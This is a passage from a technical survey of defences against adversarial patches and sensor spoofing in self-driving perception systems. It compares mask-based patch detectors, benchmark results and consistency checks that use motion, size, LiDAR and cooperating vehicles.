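where $d$ counts the pixels on which the outline and the square disagree. Suppose a patch measures 100 by 100 pixels and $\gamma$ is 0.2. If the U-Net misses 1,500 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and wrongly marks 300 others, the disagreement is 18%, so SAC covers the whole patch, along with any slightly shifted squares that also pass. This guarantee holds only if the U-Net is already nearly right. Because the size of a real patch is unknown, SAC tries several sizes. It also starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it until some square passes or $\gamma$ reaches a maximum, in which case SAC concludes that there is no patch.

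On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, pasted patches of this size cut the object detector's AP from 49% to 14%, and SAC restored it to 45%. Liu and colleagues also tested photographs of printed patches, each meant to make the object detector report a particular object. SAC reduced the attack's successes from 11 to 3 (8.0% to 2.2%), but the test used only 138 photographs.

Other methods draw a box around the patch instead of outlining it. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the object detector YOLOv2, so one network detects both people and patches. NAPGuard is a separate object detector with "patch" as its only class. According to *SpaNN*, NAPGuard's training emphasises the fine detail typical of patches, and a filter suppresses natural features before detection.

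### Entropy, sharp edges and other hand-built cues

A trained network may recognise only the kinds of patch it has seen. Hand-built cues avoid this dependence, at least in principle. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for regions where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, and smooths them. Jedi looks for high entropy. In its simplest form, the entropy of a small window is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

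where $p_k$ is the share of its pixels at brightness level $k$. A window with a single level has an entropy of 0 bits, one split evenly between two levels has 1 bit, and one that uses 256 levels equally often has 8 bits. A patch crammed with colours and edges tends to score high.

Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position. It sets a cutoff using both the current image and statistics from clean ones, keeps the windows above the cutoff, and discards scattered fragments. An autoencoder trained to rebuild patch shapes then completes the remaining regions. Jedi masks the completed regions and runs the object detector again. It can also raise an alarm whenever masking changes the object detector's output.

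High entropy is not unique to patches, though, and an attacker can make a patch smooth. In *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared masks on rotated, scaled or otherwise altered patches. Jedi's masks covered 39% of the patch area, SAC's 53%, and those of their own method, NutNet, 97%.

*PAD* (Jing et al., 2024) combines two other cues. A patch has little to do with its surroundings, and its image quality differs from theirs because it was made separately. PAD finds regions that fit both descriptions, then uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, to turn them into a neat mask. *AntiStyler* (2026) masks pixels whose style is "random", which it treats as a sign of an attack.

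### Unusual activity inside the network

A patch often has to produce unusually strong activations in a small part of the network to override the rest of the image. Zmask compares activations in shallow and deep layers with their usual values on clean images. If the activations exceed those values by enough, Zmask masks the part of the image responsible.

Such methods depend on a cutoff for what counts as strong, and the best cutoff varies with the network, the images and the attack. SpaNN instead examines how the pattern of activity changes as the cutoff rises. It adds up the outputs of the first convolutional layer at each position to get a flat map $M$. For each of 20 cutoffs $\beta$ from 0 to 0.95, it marks the positions where

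$$M_{ij} \geq \beta \cdot \max(M)$$

For example, if the highest activity is 10 and $\beta$ is 0.6, SpaNN marks every position with an activity of at least 6. It groups neighbouring marked positions into clusters and ignores isolated ones. It then records four numbers for each cutoff: how many positions it marked, how many clusters they form, the average distance between positions within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters. A patch creates a dense local cluster, so as the cutoff changes, these numbers change differently than they do for a clean image. A small neural network turns the 80 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

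SpaNN raises an alarm but doesn't mask anything. Its tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs of people, where each attacked image had a natural-looking patch that was not in the training data, SpaNN classified 90% of images correctly when the attack worked. Themis, which also looks for dense activity but uses fixed cutoffs, scored 88%, Jedi 69% and NAPGuard 66%. On a second, more varied set of photographs, the scores were 86%, 80%, 65% and 57%, in the same order.

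SpaNN did equally well on patches that failed to fool the object detector, with 92% correct on the first set. Jedi, used as an alarm, performed at chance on those patches, since masking a patch that has no effect rarely changes the object detector's output. Detecting a patch before it takes effect could matter for a moving car, because the patch may be visible for some time before it starts to work. However, all of these patches were pasted into still images, and YOLOv2 was the only object detector tested.

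*Detect and Suppress* (2026) applies a related idea to robots whose networks turn images and instructions directly into movements. Its method counters the patch in the network's internal activity and leaves the camera image unchanged.

### Regions that a model of clean images cannot redraw

Lin and colleagues' NutNet needs no examples of patches. Like MagNet, it redraws the image with an autoencoder, and it treats badly redrawn regions as suspicious. Patches make this difficult because they fill only a small part of the image, so the autoencoder can redraw nearly all of it well. An autoencoder trained only on clean images also tends to learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches.

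NutNet addresses the first problem by cutting a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, roughly the height of the smallest patches that work in practice. To address the second, Lin and colleagues pasted blocks of random noise onto clean training images and trained the autoencoder to output noise for those blocks instead of copying them accurately. The autoencoder has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million for SAC's network.

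NutNet then makes two masks. One marks every block whose average error exceeds a threshold $\kappa_1$, and the other marks every pixel whose own error exceeds $\kappa_2$. NutNet paints a pixel grey only if both masks include it. With $\kappa_1 = 0.12$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.2$, a pixel with an error of 0.3 turns grey if its block averages 0.15, but stays unchanged if the block averages 0.05. Combining the masks lets the grey area follow the shape of the patch and leaves isolated high-error pixels unchanged.

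The best thresholds depend on the attack, so a designer has to weigh missing pedestrians against braking unnecessarily. Lin and colleagues tested patches that hide a person and patches that make the object detector report a person who is not there. With the most sensitive thresholds, no phantom people remained, but AP was 80% on clean images and 65% on images with hidden people. The least sensitive thresholds raised these figures to 88% and 79%, but let the object detector find the phantom people again, with an AP of 46%.

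NutNet also did well against printed patches in videos more than 40 seconds long. The strongest hiding patch worked in 83% of frames without NutNet and in 0.7% with it. An attack that made the system detect a phantom person worked in 99% of frames without NutNet and in 6% with it.

DIFFender uses a much larger model, a diffusion model that generates images from text. One prompt guides the model in locating the patch, and another guides it in restoring the image underneath.

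### Raising an alarm or painting over the patch

A perception system can use a mask just to trigger an alarm, as Liu and colleagues point out for SAC. It can instead paint over the patch to get a second prediction that it may be able to use, but an error in the mask can make that prediction worse.

Masking also cannot recover the part of a person that the patch covers. Lin and colleagues measured this limit by replacing patches with plain grey squares of the same size. The table shows YOLOv2's AP at two patch heights, measured as fractions of the diagonal of the person's box. Without a patch, the AP was 85%.

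| Patch height | Patch, no defence | Patch, with NutNet | Plain grey square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 34% | 33% |

NutNet performs nearly as well as a perfect mask could, but its performance on the larger patch is still poor. Filling the masked area with plausible content from a generative model raised AP by about 4 points in Lin and colleagues' tests but cut the frame rate by more than half. The supplement to *PAD* reports that plain black worked better in most cases than a filling method simpler than a generative model. The choice of fill probably matters less than whether the mask is in the right place.

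### Nine defences on the same images

The results so far are hard to compare because each team chose its own patches and object detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences under common conditions. The team used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to produce 94 patches, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs to make 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people from the object detector. The attacker knows the object detector but not the defence.

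The table covers the nine defences that have no formal proof. The worst case is a defence's lowest AP across all combinations of hiding attack and object detector.

| Defence | Average AP, attacked | Worst-case AP, attacked | Average AP, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | not reported | 92.70% |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | 89.41% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | 91.41% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | 92.68% |
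| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | 86.64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | 92.69% |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | 92.70% |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | 87.86% |
| Zmask | 56.71% | 6.43% | 90.99% |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | 86.55% |

The top three averages are practically tied. NutNet has the best worst-case result but lowers scores on clean images by about 3 points, while NAPGuard lowers them by almost nothing. YOLOv7 resisted the patches best of the 11 object detectors, with an undefended AP of 65%. NutNet even reduced this to 64%, while NAPGuard raised it to 78%. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's score on clean images by about 8 points, so it was probably masking too much harmless background.

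A method's type is a poor guide to its rank. NAPGuard and SAC are both trained on patches but score 15 points apart, and the two generative methods score 20 points apart. The scores for LGS and DIFFender also need some care because, according to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues replaced LGS's smoothing with the solid fill used for other methods and had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code.

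The supplement also covers a patch that makes object detectors report a phantom person. NutNet and PAD eliminated the phantom on all six object detectors tested. Ad-YOLO did not help, because it often labelled the patch as a person too.

The benchmark measures AP, attack success, mask accuracy and computing time, but not true and false positive rates. It therefore ranks the methods by how well they repair an image, and they might rank differently as alarms. NAPGuard is near the top of this benchmark but did poorly as an alarm in SpaNN's tests. However, those tests relied mainly on a single natural-looking patch.

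### Why an accurate mask may not bring the person back

Zheng and colleagues scored each mask by dividing the area it shares with the patch by the total area the two cover. NAPGuard's masks were by far the most accurate. NutNet's were only average, but attacks succeeded least often against it. Against AdvPatch, a widely used hiding attack, NAPGuard's masks scored 65% and NutNet's 21%, but AP was similar with either defence, at 74% for NAPGuard and 72% for NutNet. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences should be judged by AP on the attacked objects rather than by how accurately they locate patches.

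The two measures can diverge. A mask that covers a patch of 1,000 pixels plus 3,000 pixels of the wall behind it scores only 25%, but it removes the whole attack and may do no harm. A mask can also miss much of the patch and still work. When Lin and colleagues masked a random half of an AdvPatch patch, AP rose from 22% to 72%, and masking 90% of it added only 6 more points. Zheng and colleagues found that defences locate large patches more accurately than small ones but recover fewer people, presumably because a large patch covers more of the person.

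### Natural-looking patches

Some attacks use image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. Two in the benchmark, GNAP and DM-NAP, make patches that resemble dogs. The table shows how many points of AP each defence recovered against these two attacks and against T-SEA, an ordinary-looking attack.

| Defence | T-SEA | GNAP (dog) | DM-NAP (dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
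| Ad-YOLO | 19.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| NAPGuard | 42.6 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| NutNet | 31.5 | 7.0 | 10.1 |
| PAD | 37.0 | 9.7 | 13.4 |

Natural-looking patches are harder to find, but so far they also do less damage. SAC and Ad-YOLO hardly helped against the dog patches. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because undefended AP was 73% and 71% with the dog patches but 37% with T-SEA, so there was less to recover. With PAD, the object detectors had a higher AP against the dog patches than against T-SEA.

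Earlier work attributed the dog patches' success in evading detection to their fine detail, which was thought to blend into the surroundings better than other patches' detail did. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between dog patches and ordinary-looking ones. They then compared whole sets of patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how differently a standard image network represents two sets of images. For patches made against the object detector Faster R-CNN, the distances were 57 to 75 among three ordinary-looking attacks and 149 to 173 between ordinary-looking and dog patches. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences miss the dog patches because they differ from the patches used in training.

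The attack TC-EGA is an exception that supports this explanation. Its patches do not look natural, but the version made against YOLOv2 was also far from most of the other patches, and it evaded both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. The evidence is only a correlation across a handful of attacks, and the explanation explains less about PAD, which does not train on patches.

### Retraining on more varied patches

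If unfamiliar patches are the problem, training on a wider range should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own collection and tested them on seven attacks. AP rose in all 21 cases, by 15.09 points on average. Five of the attacks were also represented in the training data, so the fairer test is the other two, which print patterns on clothing:

| Defence | Cloak, before | Cloak, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
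|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4% | 71% | 34% | 64% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18% | 22% | 8% | 38% |
| NAPGuard | 52% | 73% | 50% | 71% |

The gains extend to new patches, though unevenly. Without SAC's large improvement on the cloak, the overall average gain falls from 15 to about 12.5 points.

More data does not always help. NAPGuard's AP on the cloak fell from 52% to 44% when Zheng and colleagues retrained it on APRICOT, a set of about 1,000 photographs of 60 different printed patches. Variety alone may therefore not be enough. APRICOT's small size or a mismatch with the test images could explain the drop.

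### Printed patches, and people mistaken for patches

For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues used a phone to take 540 frames of 30 patches, varying the distance (3, 6 or 9 metres), the light and the viewing angle. The attacks weakened in brighter light and at greater distances. AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, which is how a camera sees a pedestrian facing the car.

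Methods that did well on pasted patches generally did well on this test too. The test has only 18 frames per patch on average, spread over many conditions, so it is more useful for finding large failures than for ranking the defences.

PAD was the main failure. It came second on the pasted patches but fell behind many other methods on the printed ones. It found the patches but also tended to mark people as patches, and painting over those regions erases the pedestrians from the image. PAD may make this mistake because a person often differs from the background in both content and image quality, the cues it uses.

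PAD lost only 1.3 points on clean images, so average scores on them barely reveal this problem. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is currently too slow for a moving car, but any method that masks regions could make the same mistake. One precaution would be to keep every box from the original image and add only those that appear after masking. A false positive could then no longer remove a real person from the detections, although phantom people would remain.

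### Attacks without a patch to find

*PBCAT* (2025) describes patches as the simplest form of physical attack. An adversarial texture can cover most of a shirt or a car, so masking all of it would also hide the object. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that existing defences, including LGS, Jedi, SAC and NAPGuard, had been evaluated only on patches. Lin and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both used patterns from a texture attack, but they pasted them on as patches.

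Patch-locating methods also provide little information about digital noise spread over the whole image, which has no outline to find. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they limited how much an attacker could change the pixels inside a patch. SAC still helped, but less as the patch became harder to see. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes no whole-image attacks, so its scores are not evidence of protection against FGSM or PGD. A designer who also expects those attacks would need a second detector, such as a compression check.

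## Can motion, other cameras and other sensors reveal a false perception?

Compression checks and patch locators examine the camera image, so they depend on what the attack does to the pixels. A consistency check instead compares the perception system's output with other evidence about the same object. Suppose a screen on the back of a car makes the object detector label the car "person". The car still drives at 50 km/h, is nearly two metres wide, and reflects a laser pulse from the same range as before, and the traffic behind it still keeps its distance. An attacker who wanted to fake all this would have to do so for as long as the car is in view.

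A single check of this kind can work against printed patches, screens and projected light. It usually requires waiting a few frames or adding a sensor, and it can't detect a false perception that matches the true one in everything it measures.

### Comparing a label with the object's track

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, uses only the boxes that a tracker has linked into one object. Each box $b_i$ has four numbers, for the position of its centre, its height and its width. A small recurrent network reads the boxes in order and keeps a running summary $g_i$ of the track:

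$$g_i = R_\theta(b_i, g_{i-1})$$

A final layer turns the summary into a class, such as "car" or "person". Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard raises an alarm whenever this class differs from the object detector's label. The recurrent network never receives the image. It learns from ordinary driving videos that, for instance, a person's box is tall and narrow and tends to be near the edge of the frame.

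The window covers the whole track, and each new frame requires only one update of the summary. Accuracy levelled off at about five frames, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. That looks optimistic because their videos have only five frames per second, so five frames show 0.8 seconds of movement. In 0.17 seconds, a pedestrian walks only about a quarter of a metre, and the network would have to rely mostly on the shape and position of the box.

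PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of unattacked objects in BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, and 8% in videos from the driving simulator CARLA. The rate was probably higher in CARLA because the object detector was trained on real photographs and drew less accurate boxes on simulated images.

Man and colleagues pasted patches onto cars in the videos to make the object detector report a person. PercepGuard caught 99.6% to 100% of the successful attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. Against an adaptive attacker using the largest patch, the rate fell to 86%. Such an attacker also makes the bounding box tall and narrow. This works best when one car follows another at the same speed, because the leading car then hardly moves in the image, much like a pedestrian in front of a stationary car.

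The remedy is to give the network the car's own speed and the object's relative speed along with each box. LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, supplies the relative speed. A motionless, person-shaped box is plausible when the car is stopped but not when it is driving at 30 mph. The table shows how many adaptive attacks this version caught in CARLA, depending on which sensors the attacker controlled.

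| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 73% |

Adding the car's own speed evidently helps more than adding relative speed, which contributes little because a growing or shrinking box already reveals most of it. Man and colleagues present the 99% as an improvement on the earlier 86%, but the 86% comes from BDD100K, so the change of dataset may explain some of the gain.

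PercepGuard also caught 43 of 45 attacks that used a monitor mounted on a moving vehicle or patterns projected onto it. Some of these attacks were adaptive. With so few trials, the true detection rate could be as low as 85%.

A rival team, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), reported a less favorable result in *PhySense*. They ran PercepGuard's published code on their own attacks and measured a detection rate of 96% but a false positive rate of 23%. PercepGuard often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. One reason they give is that physical attacks rarely work on every frame, which leaves gaps in an object's track, so the object seems to jump and therefore to move too fast.

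Object detectors also lose objects for a frame or two without any attack, so these gaps could cause false alarms in ordinary traffic. The 5% figure comes from test videos in the same collection as the training videos, and the rate would probably be higher on unfamiliar roads.

### Adding size, texture and the behaviour of neighbours

Yu and colleagues' own detector, PhySense, tries not to rely on boxes alone. A network first estimates a three-dimensional box for every object in the camera image, and each object's speed and acceleration are calculated from how its box changes between frames. PhySense then collects four kinds of evidence about what each object is.

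Size is the simplest cue. PhySense sorts the objects in its training data into bins by length, width and height, and calculates how common each class is in each bin. If 95 of 100 training objects about 1.8 metres wide were cars, a new object of that width has a 95% probability of being a car, based on width alone. For texture, PhySense samples eight small regions of the object and classifies their fine brightness patterns, since metal looks different from cloth. A recurrent network identifies behaviours such as turning left, and simple physical rules discard any behaviour inconsistent with the measured movement.

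The fourth kind is interaction. A mislabeled car still affects the traffic around it, because the driver behind it keeps a distance and matches its speed. PhySense looks for pairs of objects that are close together or about to cross paths and uses rules to sort them into 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist.

PhySense combines the evidence by scoring whole sets of labels $y$ for the scene:

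$$E(y) = \sum_k \big[A_k(y_k) + B_k(y_k)\big] + \sum_{(k,j)} I_{kj}(y_k, y_j)$$

Here $A_k$ is the support that size and texture give to label $y_k$ for object $k$, $B_k$ is the support from behaviour, and $I_{kj}$ accounts for the interaction between objects $k$ and $j$. PhySense picks the labels with the highest total and raises an alarm for each object whose label differs from the object detector's. PhySense's label also serves as a correction.

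Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on the driving datasets nuScenes and KITTI and on CARLA videos, with simulated patches and projections that turned with the object. They kept only objects that the object detector labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. PhySense detected more than 99% of these and gave the right label to at least 98%. The false positive rate was about 5% on nuScenes and CARLA and zero on KITTI. The average runtime was 37 milliseconds on a server with a powerful graphics card. On the same attacks, the image-cleaning methods DiffPure and Jujutsu restored the right label in only 25% and 11% of cases, though DiffPure's model had been trained on smaller images.

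The 5% applies to each object, so a street with 20 objects in view would produce one false alarm on average. Many of the errors came from confusing cars and trucks. Yu and colleagues consider these mostly harmless because a self-driving car treats the two much alike, and a designer could ignore such alarms.

Size was more important evidence than movement in tests by Yu and colleagues. Removing size cut the share of correct labels from 98% to 70%, while removing behaviour cut it to 83%, texture to 87%, and interactions to 89%. The size estimate comes from a neural network that processes the same camera image as the object detector, so it is less independent of the detector than a direct measurement would be. A patch that distorted the three-dimensional boxes would weaken both the size and behaviour evidence.

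In the road test, the team drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours, with printed, displayed and projected patterns on two other vehicles. Accuracy was slightly lower than on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view. Displayed and projected patterns often failed to fool the object detector in daylight, so the team tested them on roads in the evening and in garages. The test shows that PhySense can handle real footage, but the team analysed the car's recordings afterwards rather than running PhySense in the car.

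*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses another kind of evidence, an object's estimated components, to validate its apparent identity. The paper reports that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. That makes the attack harder to hide or build, though a large screen might still display a strong enough pattern.

### Monitoring the car's own motion

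PercepGuard and PhySense can only check objects that the object detector reports, so they miss attacks that hide an object. VisionGuard (2024), by Han, Wang and colleagues, instead takes its evidence from the attacked car, without using the camera.

Physical attacks are unreliable. As a car approaches a stop sign with stickers on it, the perception system may misread the sign in some frames and recognise it in others, so the car may begin to brake, release the brake and brake again. VisionGuard (2024) looks for this kind of irregular driving as a sign of an attack.

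It combines satellite positioning and motion-sensor readings into an estimate $S_t$ of the car's position, heading and speed. A statistical forecasting method also predicts that state from the car's recent motion, once over a short horizon ($S_t^{ST}$) and once over a longer one ($S_t^{LT}$). The detector enters a warning state if the car departs from both forecasts:

$$\|S_t - S_t^{ST}\| > w_1 \quad \text{and} \quad \|S_t - S_t^{LT}\| > w_2$$

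It then adds up the departures over a fixed number of steps. If the sum passes a third threshold, it raises the alarm, and the car can make a safe stop. Otherwise it returns to normal.

The defence tested by Han and colleagues works against attacks that hide, invent or mislabel objects, and it needs little computation. They tried it on nine attacks in two simulators and in physical scenarios, and report that it detected more attacks and responded faster than the two other defences they compared it with. They tested only stationary attacks that do not use screens or projectors, and assumed that the attacker does not tamper with the positioning and motion sensors.

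The case for using motion depends on attacks being inconsistent from frame to frame. Han and colleagues reviewed videos of earlier attacks and found none that worked without interruption. They also recorded 1,470 frames while driving towards a stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign was small in the vast majority of frames, whereas attackers commonly optimise their patterns as if all sizes were equally frequent. They also derived an upper limit on the chance of fooling every frame, and this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of frames. In a simplified version that treats frames as independent, an attack that works on 95% of frames has only a 3% chance of working on 70 in a row.

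However, neighbouring frames are strongly correlated, and an attacker doesn't need to fool all of them. Cao and colleagues' printed patch hid a pedestrian for 69 frames in a row, over roughly the last 4 metres. A car that had not begun to brake by then would have driven on smoothly and matched its forecast until the collision. The approach is more convincing against attacks that make a car hesitate or brake unnecessarily. Even then, the alarm comes only after the car has reacted, and a genuine emergency stop also departs suddenly from the forecast.

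### Comparing three cameras and two successive frames

In an end-to-end self-driving system, one network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, so there is no list of labels and boxes to check. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such systems that uses only the current and previous frames from the left, centre and right cameras.

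AD² reduces each image to a list of 64 numbers. One module compares the lists from the three cameras, whose views overlap, and another compares the current frame with the previous one. A final layer classifies the current images as unattacked or as affected by one of three attacks. Two attacks target the camera hardware, using sound to blur the picture or electromagnetic interference to add coloured strips. The third is digital and adds ghost objects through small pixel changes.

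Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on images from one CARLA route and tested it on another. It made no errors on 4,450 test samples, including 1,780 unattacked ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. However, 1,780 unattacked samples are too few to rule out a false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 frames per second.

The perfect score probably has little to do with consistency. Sahu and colleagues attacked all the cameras, so the views could be wrong in the same way, and the three attacks in the test were also in the training data. An older attack classifier, CyberDet, was right on 98% of the same samples. By contrast, a method trained only on clean images could pick out the blurred images but not the other two attacks. AD² has probably learned to recognise blur, strips and a certain kind of pixel noise, which is useful if a designer expects those attacks. Its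 tests included no printed patches.

### Checking the camera's distance with LiDAR

A second type of sensor gives more independent evidence. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, compare the distance that a depth camera measures to a stop sign with a LiDAR reading. Their system first converts the LiDAR range $\ell$ to the camera's scale with two fixed numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and computes the disagreement with the camera's distance $d$:

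$$r = |d - (\alpha \ell + \beta)|$$

If $r$ is below a lower threshold, RACF passes the camera's distance on unchanged. Above an upper threshold, it uses a repaired distance, which a forecasting network estimates from the preceding measurements. Between the thresholds, it mixes the two. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 metres and the simplest form of mixing, a disagreement of 0.5 metres gives the repaired value a weight of 75%. If the camera measured 3.0 metres and the repaired value is 2.6, the brake controller receives 2.7.

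RACF uses LiDAR to detect when the camera is unreliable, but not to replace it, because the test car's LiDAR scans only a flat slice of the scene and returns few points. Under strong simulated corruption, the LiDAR distance had a typical error of 0.60 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for the repaired distance.

In a closed-loop test, a small research car drove around an indoor track and had to stop at signs. It stopped in time 30 out of 30 times without an attack, 5 out of 30 with a patch over the sign, and 24 out of 30 with both the patch and RACF. (Tsai and colleagues also describe ten runs with two stops each per setting, which would make 20 stops, not 30.) Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch stayed in place for the full three seconds, which was too long for a forecast to cover. One cycle took about 49 milliseconds, with the computation running on a separate server.

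This experiment is one of the few pieces of evidence that a check can change what a vehicle does, but the attack conditions rather favored the defense. The patch covered at least 90% of the sign, because patches covering 30% or 60% never prevented a stop. It was also apparently an overlay on the camera image, although Tsai and colleagues call it physical. They started each attack only after the car had detected the sign reliably, so the forecasting network had good measurements to continue from. It could not restore a sign that the car had never detected. The only evidence on false alarms is the 30 successful stops without an attack.

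### Fake LiDAR objects without a past

An attacker can also fool LiDAR by sending laser pulses back at the sensor to create points where there is no object. Enough points in the right places make the perception system report a car directly ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents a defence called 3D-TC2, which relies on the fact that a real car rarely appears suddenly 8 metres away.

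3D-TC2 uses a motion-prediction network to predict a top-down map of the current scene from the previous 20 LiDAR frames, with a class for each small cell. It then lays each box that a LiDAR object detector draws in the current frame over the map. If the most common class among the cells inside the box differs from the box's label, 3D-TC2 raises an alarm. The box around a fake car typically covers cells that the network predicted to be background.

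You et al. inserted one fake object into each of 362 frames from ten nuScenes scenes and ran two LiDAR object detectors on them. The table shows how many fakes 3D-TC2 caught among those that fooled the object detector.

| Fake object | With PointPillars | With SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it looks, because the same rule would probably flag most real cyclists too. On unattacked frames with PointPillars, only 1% to 6% of the cells inside cyclists' boxes had the cyclist class. The share was just over half for real pedestrians, which leaves little margin, and above 80% for real cars, the only class for which the check seems usable. You et al. report a recall of about 92% for cars, covering both fake and genuine objects, but no separate false positive rate.

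The speed reported by You and colleagues is 41 frames per second, or 24 milliseconds per frame. That figure is for the PointPillars object detector, and most of the 24 milliseconds comes from published network runtimes rather than their own measurements. With the slower SECOND detector, the same figures imply about 18 frames per second. Each fake object in their tests lasted only one frame. A fake object that stayed longer would gradually build up a history, and they leave that stronger attack to future work.

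### Data from other vehicles

Vehicles that share what their sensors detect can see around corners. Earlier defences against corrupted shared data usually treat the receiving car's own data as trustworthy. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop that assumption and use the previous frame as the reference. If $n_t$ and $n_{t-1}$ are the numbers of boxes in two successive frames and $m$ is the number that match, the similarity is

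$$J = \frac{m}{n_t + n_{t-1} - m}$$

If each frame has ten boxes and nine of them match, the similarity $J$ is 9/11, or 0.82. $J$ averaged about 0.8 without an attack and rarely exceeded 0.3 during one, so a threshold between those values separates the two cases well.

To find out which vehicles are responsible, the system then splits them into two groups in each frame, combines the data within each group, and compares both results with the last trusted frame. If the split is random, each attacker has an even chance of being outside a given group, so the group contains none of the $k$ attackers with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If a quarter of the groups pass the check, there are probably two attackers. The suspects are the vehicles that are never in a group that passes.

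With five vehicles, this method identified every attacker within two to four frames on average. It wrongly blamed 6% of the honest vehicles in one setting and none in the others. It averaged 2.5 extra perception checks per frame, compared with about 7 for two earlier methods. In one test with two attackers, average precision fell from 81% to 17% under attack and recovered to 69% with the defence. A car that ignored the others would have had 56%, so sharing still helped.

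Larger groups take much longer. The method needs about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20, and many vehicles may have driven out of range by then. It also needs a first frame free of attack and a fixed set of attackers. A more basic problem is that Yu, Wu and colleagues tested attacks designed to damage the whole scene as much as possible. An attacker who added one fake car to a scene with ten real ones would leave the similarity at 10/11, or 0.91, which looks normal.

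### Signs, shifted boxes and objects that fool both sensors

Checks based on motion and size are of little use for road signs. A stop sign misread as "speed limit 55" is as still and about as large as a real speed limit sign. In CARLA, Man and colleagues treated all traffic signs as a single class, so PercepGuard could tell a sign from a pedestrian but not one sign from another. PhySense covers only bicycles, buses, cars, trucks and pedestrians. To detect stickers on signs, a designer would still need something like the brightening check in VisionGuard (2021). A consistency check for signs would have to use properties other than motion and size, such as shape, since a stop sign with stickers on it is still an octagon. Man and colleagues mention earlier work that compares a sign's colour, text and shape.

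An attack can also change an object's apparent movement without changing its label. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed pieces of cardboard around a parked car. An approaching vehicle's LiDAR system still recognised a car, but the cardboard made the car's bounding box shift and turn slightly from frame to frame. The vehicle's motion-prediction software then predicted that the parked car was pulling out, and the vehicle braked suddenly.

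Lou and colleagues report a collision rate of up to 63% in tests on nuScenes, and the attack also worked on a real test car at various speeds. PercepGuard is unlikely to detect it, because the label is correct and a car could plausibly follow the false track. A check would have to measure whether the parked car had really moved relative to a fixed point, such as the kerb.

Comparing two sensors fails if one object fools both. In MSF-ADV, one of the nine attacks Han and colleagues include, the attacker 3D-prints an obstacle such as a traffic cone in a shape that neither the camera's network nor the LiDAR's network recognises, so both outputs show a clear road. According to You and colleagues, 3D-TC2 should detect an object that vanishes abruptly but would miss one that stays hidden throughout the approach, because the motion prediction never contains it.

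MSF-ADV fools the network that interprets the LiDAR points, but the obstacle still reflects laser light, so its points remain in the data. RACF groups raw LiDAR readings by distance without using a network to classify them, and a similar check might register the cone as an unexplained obstacle. That check would also register roadside bushes and bollards. Tsai and colleagues tested RACF only on stop signs.

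## Can the detectors keep pace with the camera on an onboard computer?

A detector's speed has two measures: throughput, the number of frames it checks per second, and latency, the delay between a frame and its result. Suppose one check takes 200 milliseconds and the camera delivers 30 frames per second. Six processors, each checking every sixth frame, can keep up with the camera, but each result still arrives 200 milliseconds after its frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

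The effect of a check's latency depends on whether the check blocks the perception network or runs in parallel with it. A blocking check holds each frame back until it has finished. Methods that paint over patches have to work this way if the object detector is to use the repaired image, so they slow the car's reaction to every pedestrian, even when there is no attack. A check that runs in parallel on its own processor adds no delay, but the car acts on unchecked frames until the alarm arrives.

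### A time budget

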